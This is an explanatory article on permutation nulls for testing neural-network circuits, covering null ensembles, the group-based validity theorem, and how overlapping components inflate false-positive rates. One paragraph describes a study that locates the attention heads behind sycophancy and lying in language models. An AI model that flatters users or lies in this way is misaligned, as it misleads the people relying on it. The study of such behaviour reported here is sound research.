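# Permutation nulls for overlapping circuits in neural networks

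## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to test one against chance?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers alter a network's internal parts and observe what changes. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a usually small subset of the network's parts that a researcher believes produces one behaviour, such as naming the person who received a gift in a sentence.

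Some other small set of parts might have done just as well as the circuit. To check, researchers usually compare the circuit with a collection of shuffled or random cases, and papers tend to call any such comparison a permutation null. The comparison is harder when circuits share parts, which they nearly always do.

### The network as a graph

Most circuit research deals with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads, neurons and MLP blocks are components, meaning parts that a researcher can include or leave out.

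Components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum that each one reads from and adds its output to. A later component can therefore read what an earlier one wrote, and each such connection is an edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the components and edges as a directed graph without loops, and a circuit as part of that graph. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) writes a circuit as a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each component in the circuit and a 0 for each component outside it. Sixteen components already allow 65,536 masks, so nobody tries every mask for a real language model.

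The standard search tool is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The first uses a normal prompt, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information, for instance one with the two names swapped. In the third, the researcher reruns one of the prompts with a single component's activation replaced by its value from the other, lets the rest of the model compute as normal, and measures how much the answer's score changes. Doing this for every edge is slow, so attribution methods estimate the effect by multiplying the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer's score. The components or edges with the largest effects become the candidate circuit.

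Scoring the candidate requires ablation, which replaces a component's or edge's signal with an uninformative one. The replacement may be zero, the signal's average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is then how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with everything else ablated. In the notation of Mondorf and colleagues,

$$F = P\big(M(x),\; M(x \mid z = m \odot z_x + (1-m)\odot \tilde z)\big)$$

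Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $z_x$ holds the components' natural activations, $\tilde z$ holds their replacements, and $P$ is a measure of how well two outputs agree. Components with $m=1$ keep their natural activations, and the rest get the replacements.

That formula leaves open which replacement value to use and exactly what to keep, and either choice can change which circuit a search recovers. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

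### A rank among random circuits

The statistics are easy to see in a small network. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a transformer on simulated particle collisions to distinguish jets (sprays of particles) that came from a top quark from jets that didn't. The network has 16 attention heads that process the particles. Rai and Ganguly set each head to zero in turn, ranked the heads by how much this hurt performance, and took the top six as their candidate circuit.

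The performance measure is AUC, the probability that the network gives a random top-quark jet a higher score than a random background jet. Random guessing gives 0.5. The full model reached 0.979, and the six heads alone reached 0.953.

The candidate has six of the sixteen heads, so a random six might also score well. Testing it against chance requires a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "nothing but chance". Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no different from six heads picked at random. The test also requires a test statistic, the number to compare, which here is the AUC. Rai and Ganguly drew 200 random six-head sets, ablated the other ten heads each time, and recorded the AUC. These 200 values, called the null ensemble, averaged 0.869, and eight were at or above 0.953.

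The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. With $B$ random cases, a common estimate, which *Excess Separability* (2026) uses for a test of a different kind, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

where $T$ is the observed statistic and $T^{(b)}$ its value in random case $b$. The added 1 counts the observed case as a member of the ensemble, which stops the estimate from ever reaching zero. For the jet circuit it gives 9/201, or about 0.045. (Rai and Ganguly preferred to report a percentile, the 96th.)

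There are only 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of sixteen, so one could test every set and get an exact rank. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) describes the equivalent for label shuffles, where going through all $M$ arrangements gives a smallest possible p-value of $1/M$. But 200 draws give only an estimate. Eight hits in 200 are consistent with a true share of about 2 to 8 percent, so the full count could fall on either side of the conventional 5 percent threshold. If the true share is 4 percent, about 320 other six-head sets would match the circuit.

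One head in the first layer also makes the result harder to interpret. On its own, it reaches 88.6 percent of the full model's AUC, or about 0.868, which is almost exactly the average for random sets of six heads. A random set includes this head three times in eight. Much of the spread in the null ensemble (standard deviation 0.125) probably comes from whether a set contains it. If so, the test partly measures whether a set contains this one head, and splitting the 200 random sets by whether they contain it would show how much the other five heads add.

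Rai and Ganguly say that the circuit outperforms typical sets but is not unique. A low p-value can't show that a circuit is unique. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that rejecting its own null establishes neither uniqueness nor minimality (the absence of superfluous parts). Shi and colleagues built a separate test for minimality in 2024.

### Two procedures under one name

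Rai and Ganguly had to run their network again for every member of the null ensemble. Other permutation nulls need no new runs because they only rearrange existing numbers.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested four attention heads that ablation had singled out as important in the language model Gemma 4 31B. On a separate score for copying text, the four ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st out of 192. To see whether this was luck, the study kept the four heads fixed, shuffled the copying scores over all 192 heads 10,000 times, and counted how often all four ended up in the top 38. The p-value was 0.0013. It rose to 0.013 when the shuffles accounted for the researchers' freedom to pick the best of three scores and the best of three cut-offs.

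Such a shuffle tests whether two lists match, here the important heads and the copying heads. It doesn't measure how well the model would perform with four different heads, because nobody ran the model with those heads. Drawing random circuits does measure performance, but it requires many more runs. The shuffled labels may also belong to inputs instead of heads. *Excess Separability* looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training, and it shuffles the labels that mark which questions are under suspicion.

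Hemerik and Goeman (2019) write in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that the literature confuses permutation tests with randomization tests, which they consider two classes of test based on different reasoning. According to *What is a randomization test?* (2022), a randomization test is valid because of a physical act, such as randomly assigning patients to treatments, whereas a permutation test requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the items leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Attention heads are not randomly assigned to circuits, so a test that shuffles head labels has to rely on exchangeability.

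### Overlap is the normal case

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) contains the best-known early measurement of circuit overlap. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should name Matthew as the recipient. In Colored Objects, it reads a list of coloured things and should name the colour of one of them.

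The two circuits shared 25 heads. Four more were only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, so the overlap was 25 out of 32 heads, or 78 percent. This ratio, called the Jaccard index, is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

Merullo and colleagues took the 78 percent overlap as a sign that models reuse general-purpose machinery, but they also looked for cases where the overlap was low. A task about comparing years had an 18-component circuit that shared four components with Colored Objects and three with IOI. These overlaps are 22 and 17 percent of that one circuit, so they aren't directly comparable with the 78 percent. The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also changed in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared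 five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

The Jaccard index also treats the two circuits symmetrically, even though one may be able to perform the other's task without the reverse being true. Mondorf and colleagues extracted circuits for simple string operations and tested each on the other operations. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings with 90 percent accuracy, but the circuit for copying scored zero on repeating.

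Li and Subramani (2026) made a much broader measurement in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. Their main experiments cover five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families (an earlier version of the paper had seven models). For each prompt they kept the top 10 percent of components by attribution score, and a task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as components and once with individual MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, that differ in how they compute the gradient.

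Consistency means that the same components appear from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, a task circuit made of heads and MLP blocks was 91 to 100 percent as large as the circuit for a single prompt, so almost no components dropped out. A task circuit made of neurons was, on average, only 9.4 percent as large as the single-prompt circuit.

Li and Subramani then ablated the circuits. Their necessity score compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of matched capacity. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed. The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks, with ablated values replaced by zero.

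| Units | Attribution method | Necessity | Specificity gap (accuracy points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

A gap of 0.7 points means that, for example, removing the addition circuit typically hurts addition about as much as removing the circuit for a science exam does. The gap is this small because the circuits overlap. In the two Gemma models under EAP-IG, the Jaccard index between any two tasks' circuits was between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two halves of the science exam (0.35 to 0.56).

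Some of this overlap follows from arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, and its circuits of about 24 components consist almost entirely of those blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Overlap also depends on the attribution method. In the Llama models, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared a little under half of their combined components.

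Overlapping circuits can still contain task-specific structure. In the earlier version of their study, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those found in only one task's circuit. Removing the addition-only components from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 points on other tasks. The contrast was much weaker for the other tasks they describe.

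### Three questions to put to a null

Researchers use nulls on circuits to answer three kinds of question, and each requires a different null ensemble. Rai and Ganguly tested whether one circuit performs better than chance, so their ensemble consisted of other circuits.

Testing whether two circuits overlap more than chance means comparing which components they contain, not how well the circuits perform. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the heads behind sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, with those behind lying. In one Gemma model with 208 heads, the two behaviours shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Some overlap could arise merely because both behaviours favour the same layers, so the study's stricter null shuffled head labels only within each layer. The overlap was still larger than expected by chance ($p < 10^{-4}$).

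The remaining question is whether groups of circuits differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, all for the same copying task, while varying how common the words in the prompt were. Each model had three circuits per word-frequency range, so one can test whether circuits from the same range resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The circuits' structure did differ between ranges. But in every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, so there was a real difference in which edges the circuits contained even though what they computed did not reliably differ.

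## When is a permutation test valid, and how do shared components break it?

Suppose a researcher has 40 circuits, 20 for arithmetic tasks and 20 for language tasks, and gives each one a score. The arithmetic circuits score higher on average. To see whether this could be luck, the researcher shuffles the 40 task labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

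That count gives a valid p-value if the shuffled data were as likely as the real data under the null hypothesis. Circuits that share components often violate this condition. In an example below, a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time rejects it about 71 percent of the time.

### The validity theorem

Let $X$ be the data, here the 40 scores with the arithmetic circuits first, and let $T(X)$ be the test statistic, here the difference between the two averages. Let $G$ be a finite set of rearrangements of the data. (Moving scores among fixed labels amounts to the same thing as moving labels among fixed scores.)

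The theorem requires $G$ to be a group. This means that $G$ contains the identity (the rearrangement that changes nothing) and the reverse of each of its members, and that applying any two members in a row gives another member. All reorderings of 40 scores form a group, and so do the reorderings that keep each score in its own half of the list.

The null hypothesis is that for every $g$ in $G$, the rearranged data $gX$ have the same joint distribution as $X$. If $G$ contains all reorderings, this is exchangeability. A smaller group demands less of the data, which is the idea behind restricted permutation. The p-value is the share of rearrangements with a statistic at least as large as the observed one:

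$$p(X) = \frac{\#\{g \in G : T(gX) \ge T(X)\}}{|G|}$$

According to the theorem, $P(p(X) \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ under the null hypothesis for every significance level $\alpha$. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) give two proofs in *Exact testing with random permutations*, the shorter of which has three steps.

1. Draw a rearrangement $h$ from $G$ at random, with equal probabilities. Under the null hypothesis $hX$ has the same distribution as $X$, so it is enough to prove the result for $p(hX)$.
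2. Computing $p(hX)$ means comparing $T(hX)$ with $T(ghX)$ for every $g$. Because $G$ is a group, $gh$ runs through all of $G$ exactly once as $g$ does. The comparison list is therefore the same whichever $h$ came up.
3. So $T(hX)$ is a random pick from a fixed list of numbers. At most a share $\alpha$ of the numbers in any list can rank in its top $\alpha$, and the probability that $p(hX) \le \alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$.

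Without ties, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank in the list. Ties can only make the test conservative, meaning that it rejects less often than $\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on the sample size, the shape of the distribution or the choice of statistic. But small samples limit how small the p-value can get. There are only 20 ways to split six circuits into two groups of three, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05.

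### Random draws and the added 1

Forty circuits can be split into two groups of 20 in about 138 billion ways, so in practice researchers draw $R$ rearrangements at random from $G$. They count the $b$ draws with a statistic at least as large as the observed one and estimate the p-value as $(1+b)/(1+R)$, as in the jet-tagging example. The proof requires the added 1 because the comparison list has to include the observed arrangement.

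Many programs have used $b/R$ instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this fails, even though $b/R$ is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from all rearrangements. Under the null hypothesis and without ties, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $R$. It follows that

$$P(b/R \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor R\alpha \rfloor + 1}{R + 1}$$

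With 20 draws and a 5 percent level, the true error rate is 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

More draws shrink the excess for a single test, but it is still a problem across thousands of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those zeros. Testing each of the 5,120 attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B this way would produce about five zeros by chance.

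The correct formula cannot give a p-value below $1/(R+1)$, and a p-value at this floor gives little information about the size of an effect. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, all eight models tested with the within-layer shuffle had $p < 10^{-4}$, the lowest value that 10,000 shuffles allow, but the two behaviours shared anywhere from 58 to 87 percent of their top heads.

### Why the shuffles should form a group

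Phipson and Smyth treat a permutation test as a kind of Monte Carlo test, in which each random case is a fresh draw from the null distribution. Hemerik and Goeman object that this leaves the proof incomplete, because shuffles all rearrange the same observed data and so aren't fresh draws. The Monte Carlo argument also doesn't show that the set of shuffles matters.

The same distinction applies to circuits. Rai and Ganguly drew 200 random six-head sets for their jet-tagging network. These sets are a Monte Carlo ensemble, so the test doesn't require a group, but under the null hypothesis the candidate circuit must be another draw from the same distribution as the random sets.

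Balanced permutations are the standard example of a set that isn't a group. With two groups of 20 circuits, a balanced permutation builds each shuffled group from exactly ten circuits of each original group. Carrying out a balanced permutation and then its reverse gives the identity, which isn't balanced and so isn't in the set. The appeal of balanced permutations is that any real difference between the groups cancels out of the shuffled data. But in a 2009 analysis that Hemerik and Goeman cite, Southworth and colleagues warned that tests with balanced permutations reject too often. When the groups differ only by chance, the difference slightly widens the spread of ordinary shuffles but cancels out of balanced ones, so the observed value looks more extreme than it should.

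*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four independent numbers from the same distribution and $X_1 + X_2$ as the statistic. The test allows three rearrangements: the identity, swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The last two both turn the statistic into $X_3 + X_4$. Half the time $X_1 + X_2$ is the larger sum and the p-value is 1/3, so a test at the 1/3 level rejects half the time.

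The missing member is the result of doing both swaps in a row, which exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Adding it makes the set a group. Since this permutation leaves $X_1 + X_2$ unchanged, the smallest possible p-value rises to 2/4. That value occurs half the time, as it should.

Attempts to save computing time can cause the same problem. One method pairs each random ordering with its reverse to make the random draws more even. Ramdas and colleagues apply it to the sum of the first and last items in a list, which is the same for an ordering and its reverse. With ten items and one such pair of shuffles, the p-value is 1/3 in about 49 percent of cases.

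### Relaxing the conditions

A small change makes any fixed set of shuffles usable. Draw one extra permutation $\sigma_0$ from the set, and before applying each random permutation $\sigma_m$, undo $\sigma_0$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{m : T(X_{\sigma_m \circ \sigma_0^{-1}}) \ge T(X)\}}{1 + R}$$

Hemerik and Goeman's version of this uses every permutation in a subset. Ramdas and colleagues proved that it also works when the permutations are drawn at random, and with any probabilities assigned to them. In their four-number example, the p-value is now 1/3 only one time in six. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) uses this result to justify a test that relies on only a small set of swaps within blocks.

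The p-value does, however, depend on the random choice of $\sigma_0$, so two people with the same data can get different p-values. Averaging the p-value over all choices of $\sigma_0$ removes this dependence but weakens the guarantee by a factor of two, so the averaged p-value has to be doubled to be safe.

A valid test may still be unable to detect a real effect. *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies the difference between two group averages when the real effect is small and the sample is large. A permutation scheme has the best possible power if, as the sample grows, its probabilities of assigning single items and pairs of items to groups approach those of a full shuffle. Cyclic shifts, which move the whole list along by some number of places, meet this condition for single items but not for pairs.

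Kim and Kim also show that if the data fall into strata with different averages, shuffling only within strata gives strictly higher power than a full shuffle, because differences between strata no longer widen the null ensemble. For attention heads, the strata might be layers.

These results relax the conditions on the shuffles but still require exchangeable data, so a random $\sigma_0$ doesn't make the test valid for circuits whose scores aren't exchangeable.

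Roach and Valdar (2018), in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, drop that assumption too. They weight each rearrangement by its probability density $g_0$ under the null hypothesis. As a p-value, the idea is

$$p = \frac{\sum_{\pi} g_0(\pi x)\,\mathbf{1}\{T(\pi x) \ge T(x)\}}{\sum_{\pi} g_0(\pi x)}$$

where the sums run over all reorderings $\pi$ of the observed data $x$. If the reorderings are all equally likely, this reduces to the ordinary p-value. Otherwise an arrangement that would rarely occur counts for little.

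However, this method requires knowing $g_0$. When the density is approximate, Roach and Valdar bound the change in the error rate by the $L^1$ distance between the true and approximate densities (the integral of their absolute difference). Because both densities integrate to 1, the change is at most half that distance, so a distance of 0.1 could raise a 5 percent error rate to at most 10 percent.

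*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for regression coefficients. Its weighted tests are valid when the noise is exchangeable, and the error bound grows smoothly as the noise departs from exchangeability. To use either method on circuits, a researcher would first need to work out how the circuits' scores depend on one another.

### How sharing components correlates circuit scores

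Let $B$ be the membership matrix, with a row for each circuit, a column for each component, and a 1 wherever the circuit contains the component. Let $w$ be a list of component values, such as attribution scores. If a circuit's score is the sum of its components' values, the list of circuit scores is $s = Bw$, and its covariance matrix is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s) = B\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,B^\top$$

Now suppose the component values are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance matrix becomes $\sigma^2 BB^\top$. Each diagonal entry of $BB^\top$ is the size of a circuit, and each other entry is the number of components that two circuits share. The correlation between the scores of circuits $i$ and $j$ is therefore

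$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of shared components}}{\sqrt{\text{size of } i \times \text{size of } j}}$$

Shuffling the circuits rearranges the entries of this matrix but doesn't change the component values. Halle and Langaas (2018), in *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates*, call data second-moment exchangeable if reordering doesn't change the means and covariances. Full exchangeability implies this weaker property whenever the variances are finite. So if some pairs of equally large circuits share six components and others share none, the scores aren't exchangeable.

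For two circuits of equal size, the correlation is $\rho = 2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is their Jaccard index. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5 percent of edges in circuits for different variants of the same task. The average Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and how the variants differed. Those values would correspond to correlations of 0.46 to 0.80.

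Circuits for different tasks can also overlap heavily. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how language models grade text, the circuits for any two grading tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared about half or more of their components. A Jaccard index of one half gives a correlation of 0.67.

These conversions assume that a circuit's score is the sum of its components' values. Faithfulness is not such a sum, because components interact, but a shared component will usually still shift the scores of all its circuits in the same direction. Circuits that share no components can also have correlated scores if their components' values are correlated, as they may be for heads in the same layer.

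### A worked example: 71 percent instead of 5

In the earlier example of two families of 20 circuits, suppose each circuit has ten heads. Six are shared by every circuit in the family, and the other four belong to that circuit alone. The two families have no heads in common. Head values are independent, with variance 1 and the same mean in both families, so the null hypothesis of no family difference is true.

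1. A circuit's score is a sum of ten head values and has variance 10. Two circuits in the same family share six heads, so their scores have covariance 6 and correlation 0.6.
2. The average of $n$ scores with variance $v$ and common correlation $\rho$ has variance $\frac{v}{n}(1 + (n-1)\rho)$. For one family this is $0.5 \times (1 + 19 \times 0.6) = 0.5 \times 12.4 = 6.2$. Independent scores would give 0.5, so the correlation has multiplied the variance by 12.4.
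3. The difference $D$ between the two family averages has variance $6.2 + 6.2 = 12.4$ and standard deviation 3.52.
4. Over all label shuffles, the shuffled difference has variance $S^2/10$, where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the 40 scores. Within a family, scores differ only because of the four private heads, so the variance there is 4 on average. Adding the gap between the families gives $S^2 \approx (38 \times 4 + 10D^2)/39$, and the variance of the shuffled difference is about $(15.2 + D^2)/39$.
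5. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when $|D|$ exceeds 1.96 times the square root of that variance. Solving for $D$ gives $|D| > 1.29$. For a normal variable with standard deviation 3.52, the probability is about 0.71.

The calculation uses two approximations. Step 4 replaces the within-family variance by its average, and step 5 treats both $D$ and the shuffled differences as normally distributed.

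The test rejects too often because the family averages vary far more than they would with independent scores, and the shuffled differences vary too little. The shuffled differences get most of their variance from the spread within families, and the core adds nothing to that spread because it adds the same amount to every score in its family. Even if the shuffled differences had the variance of 1 that independent scores imply, the test would have rejected about 58 percent of the time.

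The same calculation for smaller and larger cores gives the following.

| Shared heads out of ten | Correlation | Variance of a family average, relative to independence | Rejections at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 71% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18.1 | 88% |

(The first row comes from the theorem, since independent scores are exchangeable.) Even one shared head in ten raises the error rate fivefold.

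Collecting more circuits worsens the problem, raising the rejection rate to about 87 percent with 100 circuits per family and the six-head core. Averaging over more circuits reduces the variance from the private heads but not from the core, so the variance of a family average never falls below 6. Twenty circuits with this much overlap contain about as much information about the family average as 1.6 independent ones.

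These rejections reflect a real difference in this network. One family's circuits do have higher scores, and examining the same network again would show the same thing. But the difference comes from twelve core heads, six in each family. A researcher who concludes that arithmetic circuits generally score higher than language circuits is generalising from those twelve heads while reporting a p-value that treats the 40 circuits as separate evidence.

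### Uneven sharing is what does the damage

Suppose instead that all 40 circuits share one six-head core and have four private heads each. Every pair of scores has correlation 0.6, so reordering the scores doesn't change their covariance matrix. The label shuffle is valid again, because the core adds the same amount to both families and cancels out of the difference between them.

Shared components can also make the test reject too rarely. Suppose each arithmetic circuit shares six heads with one language circuit and none with any other circuit. The shared heads then cancel within each pair, so $D$ varies less than the shuffle implies. The test rejects a true null hypothesis well under 1 percent of the time, and it would miss many real differences.

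These cases follow a general rule. Let $P$ be a reordering of the circuits, and suppose some reordering $Q$ of the components has the same effect on the membership matrix $B$, so that $PB = BQ$. The reordered scores are then $PBw = BQw$. If the component values $w$ are exchangeable, $Qw$ has the same distribution as $w$, so the reordered scores have the same distribution as the original scores $Bw$. These reorderings form a group, and the theorem applies to them.

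In the two-family example, the rule allows only shuffles within a family and a swap of the two whole families. The statistic can then only be $D$ or $-D$, so a two-sided p-value is always 1. Shuffling these circuits therefore can't provide evidence of a family difference, however many circuits there are. A test would need more families with separate cores, or it would have to randomise something other than the circuits' labels.

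Other fields keep correlated units together when they shuffle. Bayer and Spergel (2026), in *Beyond χ²*, analyse an experiment in which molecular guides direct cuts in cells' DNA. Their comparisons use 40 cells per guide, and they shuffle whole guides so that each guide's cells stay together. Brainder's *permutation tests in the human connectome project* (2015), a post on a brain-imaging blog, describes shuffling siblings within families and swapping whole families of the same type. These groups, called exchangeability blocks, suit circuits that fall into clear families. When circuits overlap in more complicated ways, randomising the whole membership matrix works better.

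### Components that differ in kind

Shuffling labels over components instead of circuits avoids the correlation caused by shared membership, but it assumes that the components are interchangeable. Components differ in depth, size and connections, and circuits include some kinds more often than others.

The shared cores of real circuits show this. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up the vast majority of the components shared by two tasks' circuits, while attention heads appear mainly in the parts unique to one circuit. In the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, the core contained many heads that attend to the previous token, and the odds of being in the core were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for these heads as for others. For heads that attend mostly to the start-of-text marker and contribute nothing to copying, the odds were 0.10 to 0.38 times those of other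 heads.

A shuffle that ignores such differences can find significant overlap between circuits whose only similarity is that they are concentrated in the same layers. Suppose a model has 208 heads, in 26 layers of eight, and two behaviours each use 15 heads. If every head were equally likely to take part, the two sets would share about one head on average, and a test at the 5 percent level would reject the null if they shared four or more. Now suppose the 15 heads for each behaviour are drawn at random, independently, from the same four layers. The two sets will share about seven heads on average, and the test will reject the null more than 99 percent of the time.

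The spread of a null ensemble can also change with depth. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same shuffle of game labels at every layer of several models. The 95 percent range of the null ensemble widened with depth in the dense models, which use all their weights on every input, but narrowed in GPT-OSS. The range was wider where the activations varied along fewer directions, with rank correlations of −0.78 to −0.98 between its width and the effective number of directions. A cut-off taken from an early layer of a dense model would therefore produce too many false positives in its late layers.

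An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering the heads within a layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes. A permutation test can build on this symmetry, but only a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, not the layer it belongs to. The natural remedy is restricted permutation, which shuffles heads only among others of the same layer or kind. If importance rises or falls gradually from layer to layer, the shuffled values need to keep that pattern too.

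### Similarities that share a circuit

The third failure occurs when the data are comparisons between circuits, such as a Jaccard index for every pair. Twenty circuits give 190 pairs, and each circuit appears in 19 of them. One unusual circuit lowers all 19 of its similarities, so the 190 values aren't independent even if the circuits are.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the similarity of circuits $i$ and $j$ is $a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ measures how typical circuit $i$ is and $e_{ij}$ is noise specific to the pair. Two similarities that share a circuit then have a correlation $r$ of at most one half. Each pair shares a circuit with $2(n-2)$ other pairs, so the variance of the average similarity is $1 + 2(n-2)r$ times what it would be if the similarities were independent. For 20 circuits and $r = 0.25$, that factor is 10, so the 190 pairs estimate the average about as precisely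 as 19 independent similarities would.

Shuffling labels over pairs can also produce impossible groupings. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 15 copying circuits from each model, three for each of five word-frequency ranges. Of the 105 pairs of circuits, 15 are from the same range and 90 are from different ranges. Most ways of shuffling the labels "same" and "different" over these pairs are impossible. For example, a shuffle might put circuits 1 and 2 in the same range, and circuits 2 and 3 in the same range, but circuits 1 and 3 in different ranges. There are more than $10^{17}$ ways to shuffle the pair labels, but only about 1.4 million ways to divide 15 circuits into five groups of three.

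The remedy is to shuffle circuits instead of pairs, applying the same reordering to the rows and columns of the similarity table. This accounts for pairs sharing circuits, but it still assumes the circuits are exchangeable, so a core that only some of them contain can invalidate this test too.

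## What should be randomised: inputs, components, circuits or weights?

Suppose a researcher claims that ten of a model's 200 attention heads carry out addition. To test this against chance, the researcher could randomise the labels that mark which prompts are additions, the labels of the heads, the choice of ten heads, or the network's weights. Each option gives a null ensemble and a p-value, but tests a different null hypothesis.

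| Randomised | Left alone | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or task labels | The network and its components | The heads' activity has nothing to do with addition |
| Component labels | Every component's score | These heads score no higher than other heads |
| The circuit | The network and the prompts | This circuit performs no better than random circuits of its size |
| The weights | The architecture and the prompts | An untrained network would give an equally good result |

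*Excess Separability* shuffled labels on inputs, *Borrowed Geometry* shuffled scores over heads, and Rai and Ganguly drew random circuits, so their p-values aren't comparable.

Some of these null hypotheses are easy to reject. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Attribution methods select edges for their effect on the task, and most edges probably have very little effect, so random edge sets are a weak baseline. Since all 75 circuits pass, the comparison can't be used to choose between them.

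### Competitive and self-contained tests

Geneticists faced the same choice when they began to test sets of genes instead of single genes. They typically measure the expression (activity) of thousands of genes in patients and healthy people to find out whether genes with a common function respond to the disease. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses. The competitive null is that genes in the set differ in expression between patients and healthy people no more often than genes outside it. The self-contained null is that no gene in the set differs.

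Researchers also have to decide what to treat as the random sample. Competitive tests usually draw random genes, while self-contained tests usually shuffle the patient and healthy labels and keep each person's measurements together. A p-value from shuffled labels gives evidence about what would happen with new people, whereas one from random genes gives evidence about what would happen with new genes in the same people, an experiment biologists hardly ever do.

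Goeman and Bühlmann give the example of a method whose developers said it could produce statistically meaningful results without replication. It can yield a small p-value from one pair of people, but that p-value is not evidence about the next pair. Similarly, someone could score 200 attention heads on a single prompt, shuffle the scores over the heads, and get $p < 0.001$ without learning anything about a second prompt.

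Drawing random genes also treats genes as independent. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 20 people in two groups of ten, with 10,000 genes in sets of 100 and no real difference between the groups. When genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.5, a competitive test at the 5 percent level rejected the null hypothesis 12 percent of the time. At the 0.1 percent level it rejected 4.9 percent of the time, 49 times the nominal rate. The distortion is worst for the very small p-values that look most convincing.

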